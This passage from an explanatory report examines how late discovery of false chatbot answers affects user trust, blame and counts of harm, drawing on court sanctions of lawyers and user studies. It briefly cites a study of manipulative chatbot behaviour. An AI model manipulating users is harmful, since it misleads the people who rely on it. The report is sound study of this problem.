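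A correction also may not fully undo the false belief. *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (2026), a study of online discussions about AI agents, cites earlier research in which misinformation kept influencing people after they had seen it corrected, and late corrections could work less well than early ones. A user might therefore trust the chatbot less but still partly believe its false answer.

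People who have acted on a false answer may also have reason to play down the error. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 for using AI to write much or all of a brief without checking it, and for not being forthcoming when the court asked about it. Users with something to lose by admitting a mistake may not be candid in a survey about trust either.

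### Blame, and harm that nobody traces to the answer

How a late discovery affects trust probably depends on whom the user blames. Users who blame themselves for not checking may keep the same opinion of the model and become more careful, while those who think it lied to them may stop using it. None of these studies measured blame and trust together after a late discovery, so this is a guess.

Courts hold the people who sign filings responsible for false AI-generated content in them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who had signed filings with AI-generated false citations had broken the rules, though it released one of them from further sanctions. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court publicly reprimanded a former federal prosecutor whose AI-drafted brief contained invented quotations. It would have imposed a harsher sanction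 if the incident had not already damaged his career.

Ordinary users are less sure who is at fault. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether chatbots control and are responsible for what they do, the average answer was only 2.5 out of 7. About 39% of participants said that a chatbot is just code, and 31% pointed to the people who make or use it. Only 4% attributed the invented article to the user's actions, compared with 12% for the wrong reservation time. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, likewise found that some participants felt something was wrong but could not say who was at fault.

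People can also blame the wrong advice. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. In games of up to seven minutes, players decided once a minute how many aircraft to send to each side. The timing of the defence had the larger effect on the score, and the defence adviser's timing was poor. Yet after a bad game, players often kept their defence as it was and launched their attacks later, which suggests they had blamed the wrong adviser.

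Parakh and Feigh attribute this to delayed feedback, but they did not compare it with immediate feedback, and players could see a running score throughout. Players may instead have found the game hard to understand. In everyday use, it is even harder to trace a failure to its source. The players knew that all their advice had come from one of two advisers in the past few minutes, whereas a person whose plan fails in June may have based it on a chatbot's answer from March, a newspaper article and a friend's opinion.

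This makes the harm difficult to count. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with a language model, looked for users who regretted something they had done because of the model. It counted a case only if the user explicitly connected the regret to the model, for example by writing that they had sent an email the model wrote and that it had backfired. The rule is sensible, since many regrets have nothing to do with a chatbot, but it leaves out everyone who acted on a false answer and never made the connection, and who may trust the model as much as before.
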